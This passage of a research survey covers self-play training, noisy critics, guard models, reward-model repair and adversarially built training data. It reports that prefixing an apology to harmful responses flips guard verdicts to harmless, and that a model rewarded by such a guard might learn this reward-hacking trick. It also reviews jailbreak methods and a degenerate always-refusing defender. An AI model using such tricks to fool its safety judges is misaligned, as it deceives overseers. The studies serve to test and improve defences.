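The flag count also hides most of the model's progress. Real failures fell by three quarters, but flags fell only from 670 to about 543. A developer who counted every flag as a failure would think the failure rate had fallen from 6.7% to 5.4%, and might respond by training more on cases that are mostly good responses.

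In practice, w may not stay fixed. An attacking model rewarded for each flag can learn to elicit the responses that the critic misjudges, which raises w. The model under training can also learn to avoid responses that the critic wrongly flags, which lowers w only because the model has given up good responses.

### Answer keys from a majority vote

In R-Zero (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the self-play system for mathematics, the solver in effect acts as its own critic. In each round, the proposer writes 8,000 questions and the solver answers each one ten times. The system treats the most common answer as correct and keeps a question only if three to seven of the ten answers match it. It then trains the solver to give that answer.

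Suppose four of the answers are 12, three are 15 and the other three are all different. The answer key is then 12. If the correct answer is 15, training makes the solver less likely to give it. A vote of nine to one would usually be more reliable, but R-Zero discards such questions as too easy. The filter also removes questions on which hardly any answers agree, many of which are probably ambiguous. Overall, the filter helps. The solver's average score on general reasoning tests was 31.2 with it and 26.7 without it.

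The researchers measured the accuracy of the answer keys for a 4-billion-parameter solver, first using GPT-4o's answers as the reference and then Gemini's. They also tried having a single model write and answer the questions.

| Round | Key accuracy, GPT-4o as reference | Key accuracy, Gemini as reference | Key accuracy with a single model, Gemini as reference | Average mathematics score, two models |
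|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 63.4% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 46.6% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 32.6% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not reported | 42.2% | 33.8% | 46.5 |

Both reference models show a steady decline, but by the third round their results differ by 14 percentage points. The two checks may have used different questions, which could explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues also found that more and more of R-Zero's questions were invalid, so some of the answer keys marked wrong probably belong to questions with no right answer.

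*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline using reference answers that a stronger model proposed and people verified and corrected. When an 8-billion-parameter solver trained on questions from an unguided proposer, the accuracy of its majority vote fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. *VisPlay* (2025), which applies self-play to questions about images, estimates a fall from 72% to 61%. *D²Evo* (2026) may be an exception. Its proposer bases new questions on existing ones, and its majority-vote answers agreed more often with GPT-5.2's in later rounds, even though the questions became harder.

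How much damage the wrong keys do is less clear. R-Zero's mathematics score was still rising in the third round, when about half of the keys were wrong as judged by Gemini, and fell only in the fourth. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong keys are not the main cause of the eventual decline. Their smallest solver, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after the first round, when 70.6% of its keys were correct. They suspect that training only on a model's own output reduces variety or amplifies the model's biases.

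Their comparison does rule out a single level of key accuracy below which every model declines. But a small model may tolerate fewer wrong keys than a large one, and key accuracy fell for every model size they tested. A more direct test would train two copies of one solver on the same questions, one with the original keys and one with corrected keys.

### Critics that invent problems

When a critic explains what is wrong with a response, people can check the explanation. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to read a programming question and ChatGPT's answer and comment on the passages that contained errors.

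Researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so that the researchers would know where the errors were. The contractors tried each bug on an existing critic and aimed for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. For comparison, the researchers also collected ChatGPT's own bugs that a human rater had noticed.

The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot, but they differed from the errors ChatGPT normally made. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. Testing only on inserted bugs would have exaggerated the critic's advantage.

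The inserted bugs were still useful for training. In an automated evaluation, critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both kinds of bug. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less about the quality of a critique when they had no known bug to look for.

When a CriticGPT critique made more claims, it was more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and problems that did not exist. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques of an answer and choosing the one with the highest sum of a quality score and a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which caught more bugs but invented more problems. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

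The best setting probably depends on how common real failures are. In the second round of the invented example, a critic that caught every failure instead of 90% of them would add five real cases to the training set. If that also raised the share of good responses the critic wrongly flagged by one percentage point, it would add about 100 false cases.

The researchers then ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, other contractors reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

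The critic helped people find serious errors they would otherwise have missed, though about three quarters of its reports did not lead to a confirmed serious problem. Some of those reports may have identified minor faults. But some of the confirmed problems may not have been real, since a persuasive critique can mislead its reader.

McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could learn to insert more natural bugs than people do. Wei, Sun and colleagues later built a self-play system in which a model plants bugs in real software, although its purpose was to train a model to repair them. Some newer systems also train the critic during self-play. *J-Zero* (2026), for instance, trains a judge together with the proposer and solver. A judge that changes between rounds might make fewer mistakes, but if failures fall, the developer needs an independent check to tell whether the solver has improved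 or the judge has become more lenient.

### Safety judges that mistake an apology for a refusal

In safety work, the critic is often a guard model, a classifier that labels prompts and responses as harmful or harmless. Some guard models' errors follow a clear pattern. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of labelled responses that developers use to train guards. In the first, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "unharmful". In the second, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful". A guard could get nearly all of these examples right by treating any response that contains a refusal phrase as safe.

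To test for this shortcut, the researchers added a sentence such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to the beginning of harmful responses, leaving the harmful content in place. WildGuard-7B, a guard trained on the first collection, had originally flagged 67% of 282 harmful responses. At least one of three refusal sentences changed its verdict to harmless for 38% of the 282, which is more than half of those it had flagged. Neutral additions such as "The capital of France is Paris" changed the verdict for fewer than 1%.

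The effect grew as the refusal became more complete. "I cannot" alone changed 4.6% of the verdicts, compared with 37.7% for the full apology. The shortcut also appeared in LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers have not disclosed their training data. Two guards trained on a wider range of safe responses were much less affected, with rates of around 5%, only slightly above their rates for neutral sentences.

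The researchers reduced the problem in seven guards by suppressing a small set of internal components they had linked to the shortcut. On average, the share of harmful responses that the guards missed because of an added refusal fell from 16.4% to 3.4%.

A developer who used an affected guard to select failures would tend to miss responses that apologise and then give harmful instructions. If the developer also rewarded a model for the guard's approval, the model might learn to put an apology before harmful content. Feng and colleagues tested the guards but did not train models against them, so this second effect remains a possibility.

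Misses of this kind would also worsen the results in the invented example. In the first round, the critic missed 20 of the 200 real failures. If training fixed only the kinds of failure the critic could recognise, those 20 would still be among the 50 left in the second round. The critic would catch 30 of the 50, or 60% instead of 90%, and about 6% of the flagged cases would be real failures.

### When the reward model fails too

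Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model against a reward model, which learns from people's preferences how to score responses. If the language model writes something harmful and the reward model gives it a high score, training will reinforce the harmful behaviour. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues search for cases where both models fail in this way and try to repair both.

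Their attacking model builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. A digital forensics expert might ask how to make a convincing deepfake for a courtroom demonstration, for instance. For each prompt the attacker also writes a harmful response and a safe one. A separate judge rates the language model's own response from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly harmful), and the reward model scores the responses too. The researchers sort the failures into three types:

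- In Type A, the reward model gives a high score to the attacker's harmful response, but the language model would not have written such a response itself.
- In Type B, the language model writes a harmful response and the reward model correctly gives it a low score.
- In Type C, the language model writes a harmful response and the reward model gives it a high score.

The researchers retrained the reward model on Types A and C and general data, then used it to retrain the language model on prompts from Types B and C. With both models retrained, the language model gave safe responses to 95% of the prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, up from 75%. When they retrained only the language model and kept the original reward model, the figure was 86%. That version used a somewhat smaller set of attacks, so the retrained reward model may not account for all of the difference.

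The judge in Liang and colleagues' method determines part of what the reward model learns. They argue that the method still avoids circularity, because the judge only helps to find failures and the repaired reward model guides the final training. But if the judge wrongly flags a harmless response that the reward model correctly scored high, the case will look like a Type C failure, and the repair will teach the reward model to give a harmless response a low score.

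The researchers checked the judge on 100 responses from the search for failures. Three security researchers agreed with all of its "safe" verdicts and, on average, with 96% of its "unsafe" ones. A second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with 98% of the "safe" verdicts and 97% of the "unsafe" ones. This high agreement comes from a search in which failures were common, with a discovery rate of 63.5%. When the researchers attacked the repaired system, the rate was 4.3%, and they describe many of the remaining failures as ambiguous.

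The first check may not apply to the second round, as a rough calculation shows. If the judge flagged 63.5% of responses and 4% of those flags were wrong, then about 2.5% of all responses were harmless but flagged. Around 39% of responses were harmless, so the judge wrongly flagged roughly 6.5% of them. At that rate, false flags alone could account for the second round's entire 4.3% discovery rate. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a handful of disputed responses and the discovery rate also counts failures of the reward model. But the researchers would need people to check the second round's failures to know how many were real.

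### Several judges, executable checks and human audits

Developers commonly try to catch a critic's mistakes by adding more judges. If two judges had the error rates in the invented example and made mistakes independently, keeping only the cases both flagged would leave about 41 real failures and 25 false ones in the second round. The share of real failures would rise from 8% to 62%, but the judges would miss 19% of real failures instead of 10%.

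Most of that benefit disappears if the judges make the same mistakes. If the second judge repeated 60% of the first one's false flags, about 299 false cases would remain, and only 12% of the selected cases would be real. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that guards from different developers can share errors, especially when their training data has the same imbalance. A 97% agreement rate between two judges can't reveal mistakes they both make.

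R-Zero offers some evidence that separate models help. Its answer keys were 71.0% accurate in the first round with two models and 63.4% with one, even though both models started as copies of the same system. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) goes further and takes the key from a pooled vote among several variants of the solver, though variants of one model may still misunderstand the same kinds of question.

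A developer can also require a clearer majority. Wei, Ding and colleagues discarded questions unless the leading answer had at least 1.6 times as many votes as the next, so a vote of six to three would pass but five to four would not. They also recorded the solver's recurring errors and used the record to guide new questions. On the same set of fifth-round questions, the solver's majority vote was correct 65% of the time with neither measure, 72% with the error record alone and 75% with both.

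Even a clear majority can be wrong when most attempts contain the same error. One question in that experiment asked for the sum of the solutions to √(x + 6) = x. Squaring both sides gives two candidates, 3 and −2, but −2 doesn't satisfy the original equation, so the answer is 3. In an early attempt, the solver accepted both candidates and answered 1. If nine out of twelve attempts had made the same mistake, 1 would have been the majority answer by a wide margin.

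Executable checks avoid voting. According to *LongZero* (2026), *Absolute Zero* (2025) verifies its coding tasks by running code. If the task is to predict what a program prints, running the program gives the answer. But this doesn't show whether the output is worth knowing, and the Lean compiler likewise accepted proofs of convoluted theorems. A check also covers only what its author thought to test. If a function has to sort a list and none of the test lists contains a repeated number, a program that deletes repeated numbers would pass.

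A program can answer only some safety questions. It can confirm that an agent sent an email an attacker had asked for, but it can't decide whether a paragraph is manipulative.

People can judge such cases, but slowly and imperfectly. McAleese and colleagues' contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to review one piece of code. When they started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some, and the combined reviews contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. They added comments less often, so a bug that CriticGPT had missed could easily remain. People may also disagree about ambiguous cases, such as the failures left in Liang and colleagues' repaired system, and a larger audit won't settle those.

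Human audits are much better at measuring false flags than misses. In the invented example, reviewing 100 flagged cases in each round would usually reveal that the share that were real failures had fallen from 27% to 8%. But by the second round, the critic would have missed five real failures among about 9,460 unflagged responses, and a random audit of 1,000 of those responses would more likely than not find none. A developer could instead plant known failures and count how many the critic catches, but planted failures can differ from the ones a model produces by itself, as with the inserted bugs.

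## Do constructed hard cases teach what natural ones teach?

McAleese and colleagues trained better critics with planted bugs than without them, even though planted bugs differ from the bugs ChatGPT writes by itself. Unnatural constructed cases can therefore still teach a model something useful. Researchers can measure how much by training one copy of a model on constructed hard cases and another on ordinary ones, then comparing the copies on inputs from neither source.

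In some of the most careful experiments of this kind, from 2021, people wrote the hard cases. A person who earns a bonus for each mistake a model makes has much the same incentive as a proposer rewarded for failures, so the results are also relevant to cases that models write.

### A randomised trial in question answering

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned 741 people to three groups and had them write questions about short Wikipedia passages. Each answer had to be a phrase from the passage. In two groups, writers saw a model's answer to each question and earned an extra 15 cents if it was wrong. One group worked against BERT and the other against ELECTRA, both small language models by current standards. The third group wrote ordinary questions without a model. All three groups had the same passages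 and base pay, so any consistent difference between their questions should come from the attempt to fool a model.

The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, all about passages where at least one question had fooled BERT. The first set contained the questions that fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the adversarial writers' questions about those passages, whether or not they fooled BERT, and the third contained ordinary questions. The table shows how often RoBERTa, a related model that none of the writers had worked against, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

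| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random selection of adversarial writers' questions | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa, from an earlier study | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP (also adversarial) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
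| BioASQ (biomedical) | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |

Training on adversarial questions improved performance on adversarial tests but reduced it on most others. The losses were larger for BERT itself. It did significantly better on 9 of 12 existing question collections after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial ones, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points on six of them.

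The questions that had fooled BERT were worse training data than the random selection on the ordinary collections in the table. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may change the questions more than succeeding does. Labelling errors could also explain part of the difference, because other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. Selecting apparent failures raises the share of wrong answer keys, much as it raises the share of false flags from a critic.

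The adversarial writers also asked about different things. In a sample of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 were about when something happened and 220 were about who did it. Among the same number of questions that fooled BERT, only 50 were about when and 159 about who. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so writers who wanted the bonus had a reason to avoid them. But people who use a question-answering system still want dates and names. A few writers also produced contrived questions despite instructions not to, such as one asking for the number in the passage that was one digit less than the largest number.

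### Twenty rounds instead of one

A single round of writing adversarial examples may be too short to show their benefits. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). They studied inference, where a model reads a paragraph and decides whether a new sentence definitely follows from it. They used only ten paragraphs, all from Project Gutenberg, so that they could collect hundreds of sentences about each one and approximate what years of collection might achieve on a wider range of text.

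In every round, one group of workers wrote 550 sentences without a model, and another group wrote 550 meant to fool a fixed model. A third group wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after each round on everything the group had written. At least three other workers labelled every sentence, and the researchers discarded those with too much disagreement. This left 7,684 sentences from the group without a model, 7,102 from the group with the fixed model and 6,911 from the group with the changing model.

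Eight specialists, including three of the researchers, wrote a separate test of 1,000 sentences about the same paragraphs. They aimed for challenging sentences but did not write them against a model. Over the first four rounds, training on ordinary sentences gave the best accuracy on this test, but the gains soon levelled off. By the twentieth round, training on sentences written against the changing model gave 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary sentences, whose accuracy was therefore about 79%. People averaged 93.2%.

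These sentences also helped a newer model, ALBERT, though by a smaller margin. It reached 85.8% after training on them and 83.1% after training on ordinary ones. But on two existing inference tests, HANS and MNLI, all three kinds of training gave about the same accuracy, which was close to the model's accuracy before any of this training.

The changing model probably encouraged writers to vary their methods. Writers fooled the fixed model at a roughly constant rate, so they could keep earning bonuses with the same trick. Their success rate against the changing model fell as it improved. The researchers measured how closely each sentence resembled the most similar one in its set, where a lower score means more variety. The average was 39.5 for sentences written against the changing model, 41.2 for those written freely and 41.9 for those written against the fixed model.

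Even so, by the twentieth round the sentences written against the fixed model had become better training data than the ordinary ones, possibly because they offered fewer shortcuts. A model that saw only the new sentence, without the paragraph, could guess 75.4% of the labels in the ordinary set but only about 70% in either adversarial set. Ordinary writers can create shortcuts, for example by using certain words mostly in false sentences, and a model that learns to rely on them will do worse when they are absent.

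The sentences written against the changing model also grew more complex over time and ended up longer on average than the others. Several people had checked each of these sentences, whereas many of R-Zero's questions, which also grew longer, were invalid. A typical sentence from the last round, about the scientist Michael Faraday, reads "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts." It requires some counting, but a person could plausibly ask about it.

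### Adversarial questions written by a model

Writing adversarial questions by hand is slow, so in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to imitate the human writers. The model learned from 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions and 30,000 questions people had written to fool three earlier models. It then generated new questions, and six question-answering models helped to filter them and correct their answers, which left 314,811 questions.

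They then trained a question-answering model on the synthetic questions, followed by the human-written ones, and compared it with a model trained only on the human-written ones. The synthetic questions improved results on 9 of the 12 collections that Kaushik and colleagues had used. The researchers also recruited new people to attack the models, assigning each person to a model at random without revealing which one. On average, 17.6% of questions fooled the model trained without synthetic data, compared with 8.8% for the model trained with it.

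This is a large improvement, but the better model was also trained on over 300,000 more questions. Bartolo and colleagues didn't train a model for comparison on the same number of synthetic questions in an ordinary style, so the benefit may have come from the extra data. But more synthetic data did not always help. When they added another 1.5 million questions about other Wikipedia passages, the share of questions that fooled the model rose from 8.8% to 12.3%.

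A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of style. The researchers trained three question generators, one on ordinary questions, one on adversarial questions and one on both, and had each produce about 87,600 questions. They trained question-answering models on each set and scored them out of 100 by how well the words in their answers overlapped with the correct ones. On ordinary SQuAD questions, the models scored 82.6 with the ordinary generator's data, 80.1 with the adversarial generator's and 84.7 with the mixed generator's. On questions that people had written to fool RoBERTa, the scores were 22.3, 33.3 and 28.8 respectively.

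An adversarial style again helped most on adversarial tests and slightly lowered performance on ordinary ones. Even this comparison wasn't quite equal, because the adversarial writer was trained on three times as many questions as the ordinary one. It also made more mistakes. The researchers checked 30 questions from each writer and found that 23 of the adversarial writer's were valid, compared with 27 of the ordinary writer's and 28 of the mixed writer's. Most of the invalid questions did not match the answer the writer had been given.

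### Why the three experiments reached different conclusions

The results of Kaushik and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The first study's adversarial sets had about three questions per passage, while the second's eventually had around 700 sentences per paragraph. In the second study's early rounds, when there was much less data, ordinary sentences also did better than adversarial ones. How often the model changes can't be the whole explanation, because sentences written against a model that never changed also overtook ordinary ones. The amount of data about each passage may matter as much.

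The results also depend on the test. Wallace and colleagues found their advantage on new sentences about the ten paragraphs used in training, but it disappeared on other text. The 12 collections in the randomised trial mostly involved other text and other styles of question. Adversarial cases may teach a model to handle familiar text more thoroughly without preparing it for the unfamiliar text that most deployed systems receive a lot of.

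Wallace and colleagues also started with a model already trained on three large collections of ordinary inference examples, so it didn't have to learn the whole task from adversarial ones. In the randomised trial, adding ordinary data helped unevenly. After the researchers added 23,100 existing questions to each training set, RoBERTa still did worse on TriviaQA when trained on randomly selected adversarial questions than on ordinary ones, but the gap shrank from 3.7 percentage points to 1.3. On SQuAD, that gap stayed at about one point, and the gap between training on questions that had fooled BERT and training on ordinary ones widened from 6.4 points to 8.4.

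Bartolo and colleagues added synthetic questions to the full set of human-written ones, whereas the randomised trial compared adversarial questions with ordinary questions that could have replaced them. Adding data can improve a model even if adding the same amount of different data would have improved it more.

### Deliberate bugs and bugs from adding features

Developers now train coding agents on bugs that other agents create, so researchers can make a similar comparison there. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared bugs that an agent introduced on purpose with bugs it caused while adding a feature. They did not reward the agent for difficulty, unlike Wei, Sun and colleagues, whose self-play proposer received a higher reward for bugs that the solver rarely fixed.

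Claude Sonnet 4 produced both kinds of bug in copies of 128 software projects. For the deliberate bugs, the researchers asked it for subtle errors that a programmer could diagnose only by running the code. For the others, they asked it to invent a feature and add it without breaking anything. If one of the project's existing tests then failed, they recorded a bug. If all the tests passed, they told the model to keep changing the code until one failed, so some of these bugs may not be entirely accidental.

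In most of the deliberate bugs, the program either kept inconsistent records of its own state or altered data that another part was still using. The instructions had suggested several bugs of these kinds, so the lack of variety may come from the suggestions rather than from writing bugs deliberately. The feature bugs were spread more evenly across categories and looked more like the bugs in real projects, according to a classification made with a language model's help.

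The unintentional bugs looked less natural in size. The changes that introduced them affected 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for the deliberate bugs and 1.2 for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real projects. However, the benchmark figure may count only the files changed in the repair, and a programmer can cause a small bug while making a large change.

Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41% of the feature bugs and 55% of the deliberate ones, while GPT-4o repaired 19% and 13%, respectively. Which source of bugs ranks as harder therefore depends on the model.

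Sonwane and colleagues next trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to imitate Claude's successful repairs. They first trained it on 5,621 repairs of bugs from two existing collections. SWE-Smith creates bugs artificially, mostly through small changes to working code, and R2E-Gym creates them by undoing changes programmers had made. They then trained copies of the model on about 1,200 more repairs from different sources and averaged each copy's score over three runs on SWE-bench Verified.

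| Source of the additional repairs | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Deliberate bugs from the agent | 49.9% |
| SWE-Smith | 50.5% |
| R2E-Gym | 50.7% |
| Bugs from adding features | 51.9% |

The feature bugs gave the best result, and the deliberate bugs added nothing. But the gap between them is only about ten of the benchmark's 500 problems, and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 did not benefit from training on repairs of the feature bugs. Its score fell from 41.1% to 40.4%, although it reached 42.2% with reinforcement learning on the bugs instead.

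Training on feature bugs, which come from large changes, didn't clearly help with large repairs either. The benchmark has 40 problems that require changes to several files, so three runs give 120 attempts. The 32-billion-parameter model succeeded in two attempts after training on feature bugs and in three after training on SWE-Smith's bugs.

Faults in the benchmark make such small differences harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends replacing it. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. These faulty tests leave fewer problems on which better training could improve the score, and a lucky guess at what a faulty test expects could account for part of a ten-problem gap.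 They don't necessarily favour one source of training data over another, since every copy of the model faced the same tests.

Earlier work on bug detection also suggests that how a bug is constructed affects what a model learns from it. In *DeepMutants* (2021), detectors did best on the kind of artificial bug they had trained on, but training on stronger artificial bugs instead of weaker ones improved performance on real bugs by 5.82%. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that injected bugs differ from real ones because they are defined by a code change rather than by a problem a user noticed and reported.

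*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) also starts from real material, reversing 13,407 bug fixes from 688 projects to teach a model how to turn fixed code back into broken code and introduce similar bugs elsewhere. The paper reports that its tasks are realistic, diverse and challenging in comparisons with real and synthetic ones. Tasks could have all three qualities and still teach a solver little, so a training comparison with equal amounts of data, like the one in *BugPilot*, would be stronger evidence.

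### Moderation models and real conversations

A moderation model flags toxic messages so that a chatbot or website can block them. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether existing training data prepares such a model for what people type into a chatbot. The researchers collected 10,166 prompts from the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in 2023. About 7% were toxic. A separate label marked 1.75% as jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content.

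The researchers trained copies of one small classifier on six older datasets, separately and combined, and another copy on half of a new set of real prompts. They tested every copy on the other half using F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a classifier finds most toxic prompts and most of its flags are correct. The copies trained on single older datasets scored from 0 to 51.6, and the one trained on all six scored 42.7. The copy trained on real prompts scored 72.1, even though some of the older datasets were ten times larger.

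One of the six was *ToxiGen* (2022), a set of over 274,000 sentences about 13 minority groups. A language model wrote them, and an adversarial method steered it toward sentences that would defeat toxicity classifiers. People judged 90.5% of the machine-written examples to be human-written. Training on the set improved classifiers on three collections of toxic text written by people.

On the Vicuna prompts, however, the classifier trained on *ToxiGen* scored only 30.5. It caught 61% of the toxic prompts and 80% of the jailbreaks, but only about a fifth of the prompts it flagged were toxic. It may have flagged too many because half the sentences in *ToxiGen* are toxic, while toxic prompts were rare in the chatbot's traffic. Its training sentences were also mostly statements about groups of people, whereas chatbot users tend to ask questions and give instructions. A case can therefore look natural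 to a reader and still be very unlike the inputs a particular system receives.

The *ToxiGen* classifier's poor result doesn't show that adversarial construction was to blame. A classifier trained on Jigsaw, a dataset of comments that people had posted online, did slightly worse, with a score of 28.4. OpenAI's own moderation tool had the opposite problem from the *ToxiGen* classifier, as 84% of its flags were correct but it caught only 12% of the toxic prompts. The older datasets may also define toxicity differently, and the classifier trained on Vicuna prompts had an advantage because its test prompts came from the same website and the same two weeks. Lin and colleagues therefore show that training on the wrong inputs hurts performance, but not how much of the loss comes from fabricated difficulty.

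### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

A fair comparison trains one copy of a model on constructed data and another on the same amount of natural data. Kaushik and colleagues also matched the number of questions about each passage, so that no training set covered more subjects than another. Datasets of the same size can still differ in how much money or how many attempts they take to collect. Wallace and colleagues estimate that adversarial sentences cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, but argue that they were still better value because ordinary data soon stopped helping. Claude's solve rates in *BugPilot* imply that collecting 1,200 successful repairs takes about 2,900 attempts for feature bugs and about 2,200 for deliberate bugs.

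The labels also have to be equally good, because they can affect results more than the cases do. When Bartolo and colleagues used their six models to check and correct the answers to synthetic questions, scores on the questions written to fool RoBERTa rose from 32.8 to 44.6, although the corrected set was slightly smaller. In the bug experiments, the worked repair serves as the label. GPT-5 repaired more of the bugs than Claude did, but a student trained on GPT-5's repairs solved only 31.4% of the benchmark, compared with about 50% for one trained on Claude's. Sonwane and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 explained its steps too briefly for the student to learn from them. If an experiment changed both the source of the bugs and the model demonstrating the repairs, researchers could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the bugs.

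The test inputs should come from real use, in their natural proportions, but not from either training source. Lin and colleagues could have drawn theirs from a different chatbot or a later month, for example. People also need to check the test's labels, since a wrong label can penalise the better model. A natural test of attacks has to be large because attacks are rare. Half of the Vicuna prompts contain only about 89 jailbreaks, so a difference of five percentage points between two classifiers would amount to four or five prompts.

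## Does self-play make a model robust to anyone but its training partner?

Real attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so developers often test a model with attacks that another model writes. If the defender trained against the same attacker, a low attack success rate may show only that it has learned to resist that attacker's usual methods. Attackers that the defender did not train against provide a better test.

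Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in 2026, comes with both a proof of safety and tests against outside attackers.

### How Self-RedTeam works

A single language model plays both attacker and defender. Training starts with 26,000 seed prompts, half harmful and half harmless, from WildJailbreak, a large synthetic collection. The defender receives half the seeds unchanged. The attacker rewrites the rest, disguising the harmful requests and making the harmless ones look suspicious. Both roles reason before they write, but neither sees the other's reasoning.

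The guard model WildGuard-7B then judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal. One part of the defender's reward depends on whether its response was harmless, and the other on whether it refused a harmful prompt or answered a harmless one. If each part is worth one point, the possible totals are as follows.

| Prompt | Defender's response | Harm | Refusal | Total |
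|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmless reply without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful reply | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Answers harmlessly | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker gets the negative of each total, so the game is zero-sum. The attacker also gets a separate reward if the judge puts its rewritten prompt in the same category as the seed. This discourages it from turning every harmless seed into a harmful request.

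WildGuard-7B is one of the guards that Feng and colleagues misled by adding apologies. Liu and colleagues also used other judges, including in their tests with outside attackers, to check that the gains were not specific to WildGuard-7B.

### Results against outside attackers

By the end of training, nearly all of the defender's responses to its own attacker were harmless. The researchers then tried three existing automated attack methods on the Qwen2.5 models, before and after Self-RedTeam training. All three adapt to the model they attack. PAIR and AutoDAN use a single message, while X-Teaming uses several turns of conversation. The table shows their success rates.

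| Model | PAIR, before → after | AutoDAN, before → after | X-Teaming, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

Training helped against every method, but the models remained much more vulnerable to these methods than to their own attacker. X-Teaming still succeeded most of the time. Its test used 50 harmful goals, so the largest model's improvement was five fewer successful attacks. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, which may explain why it gave less protection in longer conversations.

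Liu and colleagues also argue that self-play produces new kinds of attack. They used GPT-4o to sort attacks into 35 tactics. When an attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks. The self-play attacks were also harder for the original model to predict, with a perplexity of 24.74 compared with 8.62 for the fixed-defender attacks. But unnatural text can also have high perplexity, so this doesn't show that the attacks resemble ones that people would write.

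### The argument that the defender ends up safe

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe response to every possible prompt, including prompts its partner never sends. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own.

The proof uses a simpler reward than the one in training. An unsafe response scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a refusal always scores exactly 0. Suppose a defender at equilibrium would give an unsafe response to some prompt. The attacker could then send that prompt every time, which would reduce the defender's average score to −1, the lowest possible. At equilibrium, neither model can do better by changing its strategy, so the defender's average must already be −1. But the defender could raise its average to 0 by refusing everything, so the pair was not at equilibrium.

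The proof doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, as the researchers acknowledge. "Safe" also means safe according to the reward model, so any mistakes the reward model makes carry over to the result.

### An equilibrium in which the defender always refuses

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) object in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that this guarantee also covers a useless defender. Suppose the defender refuses every request, and the attacker sends only prompts for which no response can score above 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the defender already gets 0 for refusing and can't gain by answering, and the attacker can't gain by sending different prompts that the defender would also refuse.

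An ideal defender, which refuses malicious requests and answers all others well, is also at equilibrium with this attacker. Both defenders score 0. They differ only in how they treat harmless requests, which the attacker has no reason to send. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a model is useful or useless on harmless requests, even though these make up most real input.

The objection is correct for the simplified game, but training uses a different reward. Half of the seeds are harmless, and refusing a harmless prompt earns less than answering it. If the defender can recognise some of the harmless prompts, it can earn more than it would by refusing everything.

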